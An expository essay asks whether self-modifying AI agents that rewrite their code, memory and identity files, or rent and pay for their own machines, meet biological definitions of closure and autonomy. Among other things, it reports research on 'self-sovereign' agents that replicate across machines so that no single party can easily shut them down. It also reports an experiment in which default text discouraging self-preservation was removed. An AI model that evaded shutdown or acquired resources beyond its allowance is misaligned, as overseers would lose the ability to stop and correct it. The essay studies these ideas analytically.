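# Do AI agents that maintain their own code, memory and infrastructure form a closed, self-producing system?

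## What are closure and constitutive autonomy?

In theoretical biology, a system has closure when its parts produce and maintain one another. Biologists and philosophers use the idea to distinguish organisms, which continually rebuild their own parts, including the ones that do the rebuilding, from machines, which engineers build and repair. The idea goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described organisms as things whose parts are causes and effects of each other. More precise versions appeared from the 1950s onwards.

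The question now also arises for AI agents, which here means language models joined to programs that let them act repeatedly through tools. Some agents now rewrite parts of their own code, keep notes that they read later, and rent the computers they run on. Whether this amounts to closure depends a good deal on the definition, because some definitions are stricter than others.

### A flame and a cell

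In a sense, a candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts wax, the liquid wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off the heat that melts more wax. If this loop breaks anywhere, the flame goes out. But the flame doesn't make or replace its wick, which someone braided and set in the wax.

A cell also burns fuel and stops when the fuel runs out, but it makes its own equipment. It depends on enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, and on a membrane, which holds its contents together. Both wear out, and the cell replaces them using other parts that it also makes.

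The flame is a disputed example. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, report that theorists disagree about whether dissipative structures constrain themselves. These structures are patterns, such as flames and whirlpools, that last only while energy flows through them. One could argue, for instance, that the flame creates its own hot zone and updraught, which in turn steer the burning. The more finely one describes the flame, the more such features one can find. This is a weakness in the theory, and it recurs whenever someone has to decide how many parts an agent has.

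### Processes and constraints

The most explicit definition of closure comes from Montévil and Mossio's *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), which distinguishes processes from constraints. A process is a change in matter or energy, such as a chemical reaction. To cover software, the term must also include changes in data, such as a program run. A constraint channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes.

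More exactly, take a process in which A becomes B, and let τ be the time scale on which it happens. Then C is a constraint on that process at τ if and only if it meets two conditions, for which El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, supply convenient names:

- **Causal power.** At τ, the way A becomes B under the influence of C differs from the way A becomes B without it.
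- **Conservation.** At τ, the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels meet both conditions with respect to the flow of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and they have the same shape after each circuit of the blood as before. An enzyme is a constraint only at the time scale of the reaction it catalyzes. It changes during the reaction as it binds to the molecules it works on, but by the end it has released them and returned to its initial shape. Over much longer times it decays. Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on the process and the time scale.

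It also follows that a constraint transfers no matter or energy to the process it channels. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which pushes the blood. The push, they say, comes from chemical energy stored in the heart's muscle cells, which each beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which steers the release of that energy and is still there after the beat. This distinction between what a process consumes and what only directs it will be important when we consider electricity and processors.

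### From dependence to closure

Constraints don't last forever, so something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁ at time scale τ₁ depends on C₂ if C₂, at some time scale τ₂, constrains a process that produces aspects of C₁ that C₁ needs to act as a constraint. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that the ribosomes read. Both constrain the enzyme's assembly without being used up by it.

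This relation is narrower than one process using another's output. A factory press may stamp the panels that a sprayer then paints. The painting depends on the stamping, but the sprayer doesn't depend on the press, because the press didn't help make the sprayer.

Montévil and Mossio also distinguish direct from indirect dependence. C₁ depends directly on C₂ if C₂ channels the last step in producing at least one relevant aspect of C₁. In cells with a nucleus, for example, other proteins finish folding a new enzyme, so the enzyme's final shape depends only indirectly on its messenger RNA, but the number of copies the cell makes depends on the RNA directly.

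With these pieces in place, a set of constraints is closed if:

1. each member depends directly on at least one other member;
2. each member has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or not;
3. the set can't be split into two sets that are each closed.

Conditions 1 and 2 give what Montévil and Mossio call overall closure. Adding condition 3 ensures that the definition picks out one system and not two neighbours. This gives strict closure, which is what they normally mean by "closure". They concede that they have no theoretical justification for requiring directness in condition 1. They require it because organisms are tightly integrated and looser kinds of mutual benefit shouldn't count as closure.

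They illustrate the definition with five constraints. C₂, C₃ and C₄ each depend on other constraints and help to produce others, and together they form the closed set. C₁ depends on another constraint but produces none. C₅ helps to produce a constraint, but nothing in the example produces C₅. El-Hani and colleagues describe C₁ and C₅ as the points where this system connects with others. They also stress that the boundary is functional, meaning that a system extends as far as its mutually dependent constraints do, regardless of where its skin or casing is. An agent whose files are stored in several data centres can probably have only this kind of boundary.

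Closure also offers an account of what parts are for. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) identifies biological functions with causal relations that belong to a closed organization. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps maintain the organism that maintains the heart.

### The definition at work on a three-part cell

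Imagine a very simple cell with three constraints: ribosomes, enzymes and a membrane.

Ribosomes assemble enzymes from amino acids. This step directly determines how many enzymes there are, and it leaves the ribosomes intact. So the enzymes depend directly on the ribosomes.

The membrane depends on the enzymes because some of them sit at the membrane and carry out the last step in making its fatty molecules. The reaction doesn't use up these enzymes either.

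The membrane keeps the pieces of new ribosomes close enough together to assemble. Without it, they would drift away. So the ribosomes depend on the membrane, and this dependence completes the ring.

Each of the three depends on another and has another depending on it. Nor does the set split. If one takes away the membrane, for example, the enzymes still depend on the ribosomes, but nothing left in the set produces the ribosomes. The three together are closed and no smaller selection is. (One could quibble about directness, since a chemist could always divide the last step in making a membrane into several smaller steps. The definition is only as sharp as the description one feeds into it.)

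Real cells contain many overlapping rings of mutually dependent constraints, because many constraints depend on the membrane or the ribosomes. Montévil and Mossio therefore reserve "closed" for the largest such set in the best available description. By this definition a whole organism is closed, but its heart and lungs alone are not, even though they depend on each other.

The constraints in the ring can't all work at the same time scale. Each constraint has a time scale at which it works and one at which it is made, and the second is the working scale of the constraint that makes it. So each working scale appears twice around the ring, once as a constraint's own and once as the scale at which the next constraint is made. If we subtract the making scale from the working scale for each constraint, the differences add up to zero. They can't all be zero, because a constraint can't stay unchanged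 at the scale at which it is being made. Some constraints must therefore work more slowly than they are made, and others faster. Montévil and Mossio state this mixture as a general property of closure. A short observation can therefore establish little about closure. They say that a description of closure in an adult mammal has to cover time scales from a fraction of a second to a large part of the animal's life.

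### Autopoiesis and Rosen's stricter demand

This definition draws on two older ideas. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-making, in the early 1970s. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) quotes a version in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components keep regenerating the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. Maturana and Varela were thinking of molecules. In 1979 Varela described a wider class of systems, whose processes depend on each other for their own generation and form a recognizable unit in whatever domain they exist. *Closure, causal* (Mossio, 2013) accordingly treats autopoiesis as the chemical form of a more general closure. Varela's wider class could include software, because "whatever domain" doesn't require chemistry. Montévil and Mossio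 object that autopoiesis leaves unclear what exactly closes, so almost any circular chain of causes might seem to qualify.

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave a more specific and demanding account, using two terms from Aristotle. The material cause of a product is the material that becomes it, and the efficient cause is whatever transforms that material. If an enzyme f turns A into B, then A is the material cause of B and f is the efficient cause. Montévil and Mossio would call f the constraint.

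This leads straight to a regress, which Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, set out. The enzyme f needs something to make it. Whatever makes f needs a maker in turn, and so on without end. Rosen's way out was to bend the series back on itself. In Mossio's notation, with each efficient cause in front of the colon, it comes to this:

- metabolism: f : A → B
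- repair: Φ : B → f
- replication: B : f → Φ

Here Φ makes f, and the product B is also the efficient cause that makes Φ. The efficient causes are f, Φ and B, and each is the product of one of the lines. Only A comes from outside, and it is material rather than an efficient cause. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and defined an organism by this property. Mossio states the requirement as a single closed path that contains all the efficient causes.

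How much stricter is this? Let S be the system, and for any constraint X in S, let D(X) be everything that acts as a constraint in producing X. Montévil and Mossio require that D(X) and S overlap: at least one of X's makers has to be inside, and X has to depend on it directly. Rosen requires that D(X) lie wholly within S: none of X's makers may be outside. **Mutual dependence within a set is compatible with any amount of outside help in the making, provided there is some inside help for every member. Closure to efficient causation allows outside materials but no outside makers at all.**

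Suppose the three-part cell can assemble its ribosomes only with the help of a catalyst that drifts in from the surroundings. The cell is still closed by Montévil and Mossio's definition, because the ribosomes also depend on the membrane, and the catalyst takes the place of C₅. But it isn't closed by Rosen's definition, which rules out even one catalyst that comes from outside.

Montévil and Mossio present their account as inspired by Rosen's and consistent with it, so they might object to so stark a contrast, but it follows from the wording of the two definitions. The contrast matters for the first computer model of autopoiesis, which Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. Rubin and colleagues point out that the model got its essential catalysts from outside the system. That alone would make it fail Rosen's test.

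The looser definition also has a problem, because it lets one choose which constraints to include in the set. Two parts that rebuild each other would technically satisfy it, however much outside equipment they both needed. Readers therefore learn rather little from being told that a system is "closed" until they know which definition is being used and how much of the system the closed set includes.

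### Why closed doesn't mean sealed, and why loops aren't enough

A system that is closed in either sense is still materially open, meaning that it has to take in matter and energy. Its processes are open because food comes in and waste and heat go out. Closure refers to how the constraints that channel this flow depend on one another. A cell cut off from all nutrients would soon stop maintaining these constraints. So needing fuel or electricity counts neither for closure nor against it.

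The opposite mistake is to treat every cycle as closed. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill seas and seas produce clouds again, so each stage helps to keep the others going. Montévil and Mossio deny that this cycle is closed, because its stages are the material being transformed and don't act as constraints on one another. The things that do constrain the water, such as the ground and the sun, lie outside the cycle. Rivers do carve the beds that then guide them, which seems a fair objection, but one feature of this sort is well short of a set of constraints that all produce each other.

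Feedback loops cause more confusion, perhaps because engineers call them closed loops. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches a boiler on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. The causation runs in a circle, but the warmth of the room plays no part in making the thermometer, the switch or the boiler. More generally, Mossio and Bich argue that homeostasis, the capacity to hold some quantity steady against disturbance, presupposes that the parts already exist. A feedback loop stabilizes its parts at best, whereas a closed organization also produces them. They add that the standard definition of homeostasis does not distinguish a target range chosen by a designer from one that the system's own survival depends on, so it applies equally to a thermostat and a body that regulates its temperature.

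The biologist Stuart Kauffman made a similar distinction by comparing a cell with an engine. An engine does work because its cylinder and piston act as constraints that channel the expanding gas, but that work doesn't go into making cylinders and pistons. A cell uses part of its work to build the constraints that make further work possible.

### Constitutive and interactive autonomy

"Autonomous" is even more ambiguous than "closed". Froese and colleagues classified its uses in robotics and artificial life and found that researchers applied it to two different properties.

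A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains the organization that makes it what it is. Theorists usually say this requires closure, and Varela asserted that every autonomous system is organizationally closed. Some theorists also require precariousness, meaning that the system's parts would decay or stop if its own activity did not keep renewing them.

Interactive autonomy, which Froese and colleagues call behavioral autonomy, is the ability to act and adapt in an environment without step-by-step direction, regardless of who built and maintains the system. Some authors have called remotely controlled Mars rovers autonomous, while others reserve the word for robots that work without human intervention, pursue goals, or cope reliably with surprises. Froese and colleagues think such requirements are often so easy to meet that the word could lose its meaning. Constitutive autonomy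 has the opposite problem, since it applies to hardly anything except organisms.

A system can have interactive autonomy without constitutive autonomy. A self-driving car steers through traffic without a driver, but a company designed it, and mechanics replace its tyres and sensors. It has a fair amount of interactive autonomy but is constitutively heteronomous, because its organization and goals come from outside and other people maintain them. A bacterium has a far smaller range of behaviour but makes its own parts. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) applied the constitutive notion to AI, as a requirement for artificial agents with purposes of their own.

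Researchers disagree about whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not, with nothing in between. Others have proposed gradations, for example by how actively a system contributes to its own persistence or how many of its constraints it generates itself. Froese and colleagues favour treating autonomy as a continuum, though they admit that the strict notion is all-or-nothing. Montévil and Mossio treat closure as a yes-or-no property of the whole system, but they also sketch a measure of "tendency to closure" based on how densely dependencies cluster in a region of space. On a graded view, an agent that gradually takes over its own upkeep becomes more autonomous with each additional part it makes for itself, but on the strict view it isn't autonomous until closure is complete.

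### The parts of a language-model agent

To apply any of this to an AI agent, one has to know what the agent consists of. A rough list would be:

- **Weights:** the numbers, which training fixes, that determine how the language model responds. Running the model reads them without altering them.
- **Scaffold:** the ordinary program code and instructions around the model, which call it, give it tools and carry out its outputs.
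- **Persistent memory:** files or databases that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.
- **Host machine:** the processors, memory chips and disks that run the model and the scaffold, often a rented share of a data centre. The weights, the scaffold and the stored files exist physically as states of such hardware.
- **Power:** the electricity that drives the host machine, along with the cooling that carries off its heat.

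In a typical step, the scaffold assembles a text from its instructions, the task and sometimes stored notes. The host machine computes the model's response from this text and the weights. If the response calls for a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file, the scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next step. Rubin and colleagues note that a model can change its behavior during a conversation without any change to its weights. This happens because the text it responds to changes.

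In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the weights, the scaffold and the host machine's circuits all look like constraints on such a step, because they affect its outcome and are normally unchanged afterwards. A stored note that the agent reads but doesn't edit has the same role. The step uses up electricity, so electricity belongs with the wax and the food, but the cables and transformers that deliver it are constraints.

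None of these constraints lasts unaided over months. Disks fail, code stops working when the services it calls change, and developers retire old models. New weights come from training, a separate process that usually takes far more compute (processor time and machines) than a single run of the finished model. Something must make or renew each constraint, and the agent can now do this for some of them, starting with the scaffold.

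## Which parts of themselves can agents rewrite?

The scaffold is the easiest part of itself for an agent to rewrite, because coding agents already edit program files. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-rewriting program, the "Gödel machine", in 2003. It would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. In practice nobody can prove this about a real AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each rewrite instead.

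### Code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with a single simple coding agent, which is a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A fixed routine has a language model go through the parent's test logs and propose one feature to add.
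3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it copes with those, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents may get further tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

A successor system uses a similar selection rule, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give in full. Each agent in the archive gets a weight

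w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while one that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets about 0.12. So the rule slightly prefers the weaker agent, because nobody has yet seen what its descendants can do.

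Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits behind these gains were fairly mundane. One let the agent view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and another had it try a task several times and pick the best attempt. When the original agent had to do all the editing, progress tapered off early, which suggests that the edited agents had also become better editors.

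These scores are out of date. In late 2026, a starting agent with a newer model scored 64.0% on a subset of SWE-bench before it had edited itself.

The agent chose how to change its scaffold, but people decided what counted as better. The benchmarks' builders supplied the tasks, and the researchers wrote the selection rule, the archive and the routine that proposes features. The agent could edit none of these, and its weights stayed frozen.

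Calling this self-modification is also a little loose, because the parent remains unchanged in the archive and the changes are made to a copy. This is more like having offspring than like a cell replacing a worn enzyme. Nothing in the archive wears out during the experiment either, so a higher score shows that agents can improve a scaffold, which isn't quite the same as keeping one in working order.

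### How much of the loop can agents take over?

Later systems made more of this cycle editable. *Hyperagents* made the second step editable by putting the procedure that proposes and makes changes in the same program as the code that solves tasks, so an agent can rewrite that procedure too.

This helped most outside programming, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent good at editing code. In one experiment, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, but the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A more informative test moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and gave them 50 rounds to produce better graders. Their best graders gained 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those produced by the original agent gained nothing. Transferring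 only the evolved editing procedure gave a gain of 0.62, and transferring only the evolved task-solving code gave 0.10. So the agents had become better at making improvements. In the main experiments, though, the tasks, the scoring, the underlying models and the method of choosing parent agents all stayed fixed.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. In its coding experiments, one agent writes code and another reviews it, and the reviews help decide which coding agents to develop further. The reviewer stays fixed for a stretch of the search while the system develops possible replacements. At the end of the stretch, a candidate replaces the reviewer only if it does better on a fixed set of code changes already known to be good or bad. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

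The resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model at a low effort setting. The same search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%, and the model in a standard scaffold reached 68.8%. The evaluator is checked against a fixed set of known answers because, in earlier work, models that learned from their own judgments drifted away from what people wanted them to judge. An agent can thus help produce its own evaluator here, but the check on that evaluator still comes from outside.

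One could also try leaving the benchmark out. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system called ELITE that makes up to seven variants of the same parent, compares their code, and writes one descendant that combines the changes that fit together. No variant attempts a benchmark task during the search. Fixed scripts only check that the program compiles, keeps its interfaces and runs. For comparison, the researchers reran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor that picks parents by how well their descendants do. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

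| | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two older methods used the 60 tasks in the first column as feedback. With this model, they learned to do well on those tasks but hardly improved on others. With a second model, their gains carried over to other tasks better, though still less than ELITE's. The differences between the three methods in the first column are small, since one task is worth 1.7 points.

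ELITE comes closest to an agent that decides for itself which changes to keep, but it still needs people to supply some simple checks as fixed scripts. When the researchers removed these scripts, its average across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

### An agent that edits its own running code

People run these searches in a laboratory and may deploy the winner afterwards. Other agents change while they are working. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent as the first software agent to do this continuously, mainly by making itself new tools in the middle of a task.

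A more thorough case is Hope, an agent that has been talking to the public since February 2026. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hope made 1,085 recorded changes to its own code in 161 days. Each accepted change becomes part of the program that handles its later work. Some changes come from scheduled self-improvement tasks, and others from faults that turn up in ordinary use. After people noticed that Hope occasionally sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. When its reviews of its own code kept failing because they contained too much text for the model, it rewrote the part that assembles them. These repairs look more like maintenance than anything in the archive experiments.

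A panel of language models reviews each proposed change, and recently it blocked 63.5% of them. People can use the public channels to suggest changes but not to order them. Some things are outside the agent's control. A separate program starts and supervises it, its operators can stop it at any time, and it can't raise its own spending limit. It also can't delete or replace its "constitution", a document of principles that the panel checks its changes against.

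The Ouroboros scaffold did very well on several benchmarks, but the researchers tested frozen versions with self-modification switched off. The scores suggest that the scaffold is good, but they don't measure how much the agent's own edits contributed. The researchers also had no second copy of Hope without self-editing for comparison.

### Memory: notes, identity files and a timer

Running a model doesn't change its weights, so an agent can build on earlier sessions only through what it has stored. The simplest record is a complete log, but this soon becomes too long, so memory systems select what to keep and rewrite it.

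A-MEM, which Wujiang Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, stores an agent's memory as separate notes. For each new experience, a language model writes a note with keywords, tags and a short description. The system finds existing notes with similar meanings, and the model chooses which of them to link to the new one. The model may also revise the descriptions of old notes based on the new one. When the agent needs information, the system retrieves the closest notes and the ones linked to them.

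A newer design comes from the experiment that Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) describe in *OpenLife*. It works roughly like this:

- **Extracting.** A language model breaks experience down into single statements, for instance that the agent submitted a paper, or that a journal rejected it.
- **Linking.** The model judges whether two statements are related, in what way (one may have caused the other, say) and how strongly.
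- **Pruning.** Background programs compress old episodes, adjust the strength of links and remove some of them.
- **Rereading.** An ordinary program follows the links from a relevant statement and collects what it finds, without calling the model again.

After about ten weeks, the main part of one agent's memory was a graph of 2,690 items and 10,210 links. The researchers tested it with twelve questions. The answers scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, against 2.36 for a method that gives the model an index of the whole memory. With only twelve questions, graded by a language model, this difference could easily be chance. The difference in tokens (word fragments) is harder to dismiss, since the graph used about 700 per question and the index about 20,000, although the index gave broader answers.

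Such notes help an agent only if something makes it run again and read them. In OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform that OpenLife is built on, a timer called a heartbeat starts a session at intervals, even if nobody has written to the agent. The scaffold then loads text files into the model's context, including SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, which describe what the agent is and how it should behave, and the model acts on them. In OpenLife the agent may also rewrite these files, so the next session can start from a self-description the agent wrote in an earlier one.

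People usually write the first version of an agent's identity file. OpenClaw's defaults present the agent as an assistant and discourage self-preservation, and OpenLife's researchers removed these parts. An agent may later revise the file heavily, but the original reflects someone else's purposes.

An agent that rewrites its files changes part of itself, because the agent includes its files as well as its model. Its activity produces those files, and they affect what it does next. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, partly because it isn't the product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. This seems right about a model with fixed weights, even when the agent keeps notes.

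Memory's larger weakness is that usually nobody tests the edits. A misleading note doesn't crash or fail a benchmark, as a change to the scaffold can, and often only the model that wrote the note decides whether to keep it.

### When edits make an agent worse

Memory can be useful. On CL-Bench, a test of learning over a series of related tasks, Ouroboros scored 0.230 with persistent memory, while a simpler method that kept the whole history in the prompt scored 0.196. But Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that some stored lessons went out of date when the data format changed, that the system sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong subject, and that it wrote down some useful lessons only after the task they would have helped with.

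An agent in the *Hyperagents* experiments changed the instructions for its paper reviewer because the reviewer had been too harsh. The next version accepted 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The agent noted that it had overcorrected and tightened the criteria again. It could notice this because the experiment kept supplying external scores.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had three models revise their scaffolds without such scores, using only their own reading of how earlier attempts had gone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, and the other two models gained less than two points each. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best one worked better for all three. The researchers conclude that revising a scaffold probably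 requires a reliable outside signal of correctness. Task-specific revision did produce large gains in long games, but these give detailed feedback during play.

This seems to conflict with ELITE, which improved a lot without any task scores. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and methods, so it's hard to know which difference matters. One plausible explanation is that ELITE compares several working programs, whereas the models in the Terminal-Bench study had to work out from their own attempts what had gone wrong. ELITE also had its fixed scripts, and it collapsed without them.

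An agent may lose abilities it had before even when its average score rises. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four methods of self-modification to two scaffolds on two benchmarks, and ran each of the sixteen resulting agents eight times on every task. Eleven became more reliable on average. But all sixteen failed every attempt at some tasks that the original agent had completed at least once, and eight of the eleven improved agents cost more per attempt. One scaffold allowed changes only to its outer layer, such as prompts, stored skills and configuration. On that scaffold, two of the four methods made the agent less reliable on both benchmarks. Each of these four losses was small, between 0.8 and 2.2 points, and could be noise on its own.

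According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), how an agent can update its memory, prompts or strategies without breaking something else is an open problem. A laboratory search can tolerate many bad edits because its archive still contains the good versions. An agent with only one running copy needs a way to restore a working version. Hope has a history of its earlier code and can return to a previous version, but it can't rewrite the program that supervises it and handles crashes.

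### Weights: the model writes the lesson, but who runs the training?

Changing the weights would alter the model itself, including how it responds when no notes are loaded. The best-known attempt is SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) by Adam Zweiger and colleagues. The model reads a new passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. It can also choose some of the training settings. A training program then uses this material to adjust the weights. The system tests the adjusted model and rewards material that led to better answers, so over many rounds the model learns to write more useful material.

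SEAL's edits can also do damage. As updates accumulate, its performance on earlier material declines, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In SEAL, the model writes its own training material, and the researchers supply nearly everything else, including the original weights, the training program, the machines, and the questions used to judge whether an update helped. Self-play training on software, which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues described later in 2025, divides the work in a similar way. The model creates its own exercises by planting bugs in existing programs and then learns to repair them, but the researchers' training program updates the weights. By 2026 other projects were working on changing scaffold and weights together, including *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) and a system called HELIX.

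Most of the agents in this section are further than SEAL from rewriting their weights. They call their models through a company's service, sending and receiving text without access to the weights, so the most they can do is switch to another model. Hope can do this in principle, although its operators treat a switch as a change that needs auditing, since a new model may behave quite differently. Switching still replaces one model made by other people with another.

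The Darwin Gödel Machine paper raises the possibility of agents that rewrite their own training programs and train new models, but leaves this for later because of the cost. Some models have publicly available weights, so an agent with enough rented processors could in principle start such a training run. It would still need an existing model to start from and a way to pay for the processors.

The table sets out who or what does the editing and judging in typical cases.

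| Part | Editor | Evaluator | What the edit leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold in the Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent agent, working on a copy | Benchmarks and a selection rule, both made by people | Weights, archive, selection rule, routine that proposes features |
| Scaffold in Hope | The running agent, sometimes after a complaint from users | A panel of language models, under settings the owner chooses | Weights, supervising program, protected principles, spending limit, stop command |
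| Notes | The agent's language model, with programs that compress and prune | Usually the same model | Weights, code that stores and retrieves the notes |
| Identity files | Developers at first, then the agent where they allow it | Usually the same model | Weights, timer, code that loads the files |
| Weights in SEAL | A training program run by researchers, using material the model writes | Test questions that the researchers supply | Training program, test questions, hardware |

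## Can agents obtain and pay for the machines they run on?

People supplied and paid for the machines that the agents in the previous section ran on. Hope, for instance, can rewrite its code but can't raise its spending limit. If its operators stopped paying for its host machine, its repairs wouldn't keep it running. An agent can't build a processor, but it might earn money and rent one.

### The self-sovereign agent

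In an April 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues call a lasting AI system a "self-sovereign agent" if it keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without people helping to maintain it. They list four properties. An agent has operational independence if it performs tasks without real-time oversight, and resource autonomy if it can get and manage enough money, computing credit or paid services to run without a fixed human sponsor. It has persistence if no single party can easily shut it down, and adaptive capability if it can change its strategies and tools when conditions change.

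They arrange the path to such an agent in four levels:

1. The agent carries out long tasks with tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, money and machines. Stopping the process or cancelling its credentials ends it.
2. The agent controls its own funds, buys the services it needs and earns enough to cover them. It still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever controls that can stop it, whatever its balance.
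3. The agent can set up copies of itself on other machines, so that it outlasts the loss of any one of them.
4. The agent also updates its strategies, tools and code as platforms and markets change, and tests the updates before using them. Its developer could launch it and walk away.

Real agents don't have to reach these levels in order. Hope already does much of the self-modification that defines level 4, but it is still at level 1 when it comes to money.

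The word "sovereign" also suggests more independence than the definition requires. Even at level 4, the agents Qu and colleagues consider have a top-level goal set by their developer, such as surviving or earning steadily, and don't rewrite it. Qu and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the risks easier to analyze, and they don't recommend building such agents. A level 4 agent must also keep getting the use of processors and models, but the four properties don't require it to make or train them itself.

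### When does an agent break even?

To reach level 2, an agent has to satisfy this condition over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs on the right are, in order, running the model (inference), using outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

Suppose an agent takes on 20 small jobs a week at $60 each, with the following costs. All the numbers are invented.

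| Weekly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inference | $240 |
| Tools | $40 |
| Cloud | $30 |
| Transaction fees | $10 |
| Retries | $80 |
| **Total** | **$400** |

The agent would earn $1,200 if clients accepted every job, so it covers its $400 in costs when they accept a third of them. At a 40% acceptance rate, it can expect to earn $480, leaving a surplus of $80. If the price of running the model halved, and the cost of retries with it, total costs would fall to $240 and the agent would break even at a 20% acceptance rate.

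The agent can still run out of money even if it breaks even on average. It needs seven accepted jobs to cover a week's costs. At an acceptance rate of 40%, if each job succeeds or fails independently, it gets six or fewer in about one week in four. A few such weeks in a row could empty a small account, so Qu and colleagues expect agents to keep reserves.

Good data on real profits are scarce because benchmarks seldom measure revenue and costs together. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. These figures suggest that cheap agents doing narrow work may not be far from breaking even, but they come from different systems, so they don't show that anyone made a profit.

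The strongest models can cost much more. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of demanding benchmarks. At that price, the 20 jobs in the example would cost $531 in inference alone, so an agent would have to save such a model for better-paid work.

### Can agents do work that people pay for?

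Qu and colleagues discussed the obstacles to self-funding and cited an October 2025 result from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agent had completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. In November 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting.

The index is especially relevant here because its projects have prices. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, it contains 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, worth over $144,000 in total. They include architecture, animation and data analysis, and a typical one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

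The average project is therefore worth about $600. Multiplying this by the acceptance rate gives a rough idea of what an agent could expect to earn per attempt:

| Agent or model | Reported | Projects accepted | Expected pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% | $97 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | $248 |

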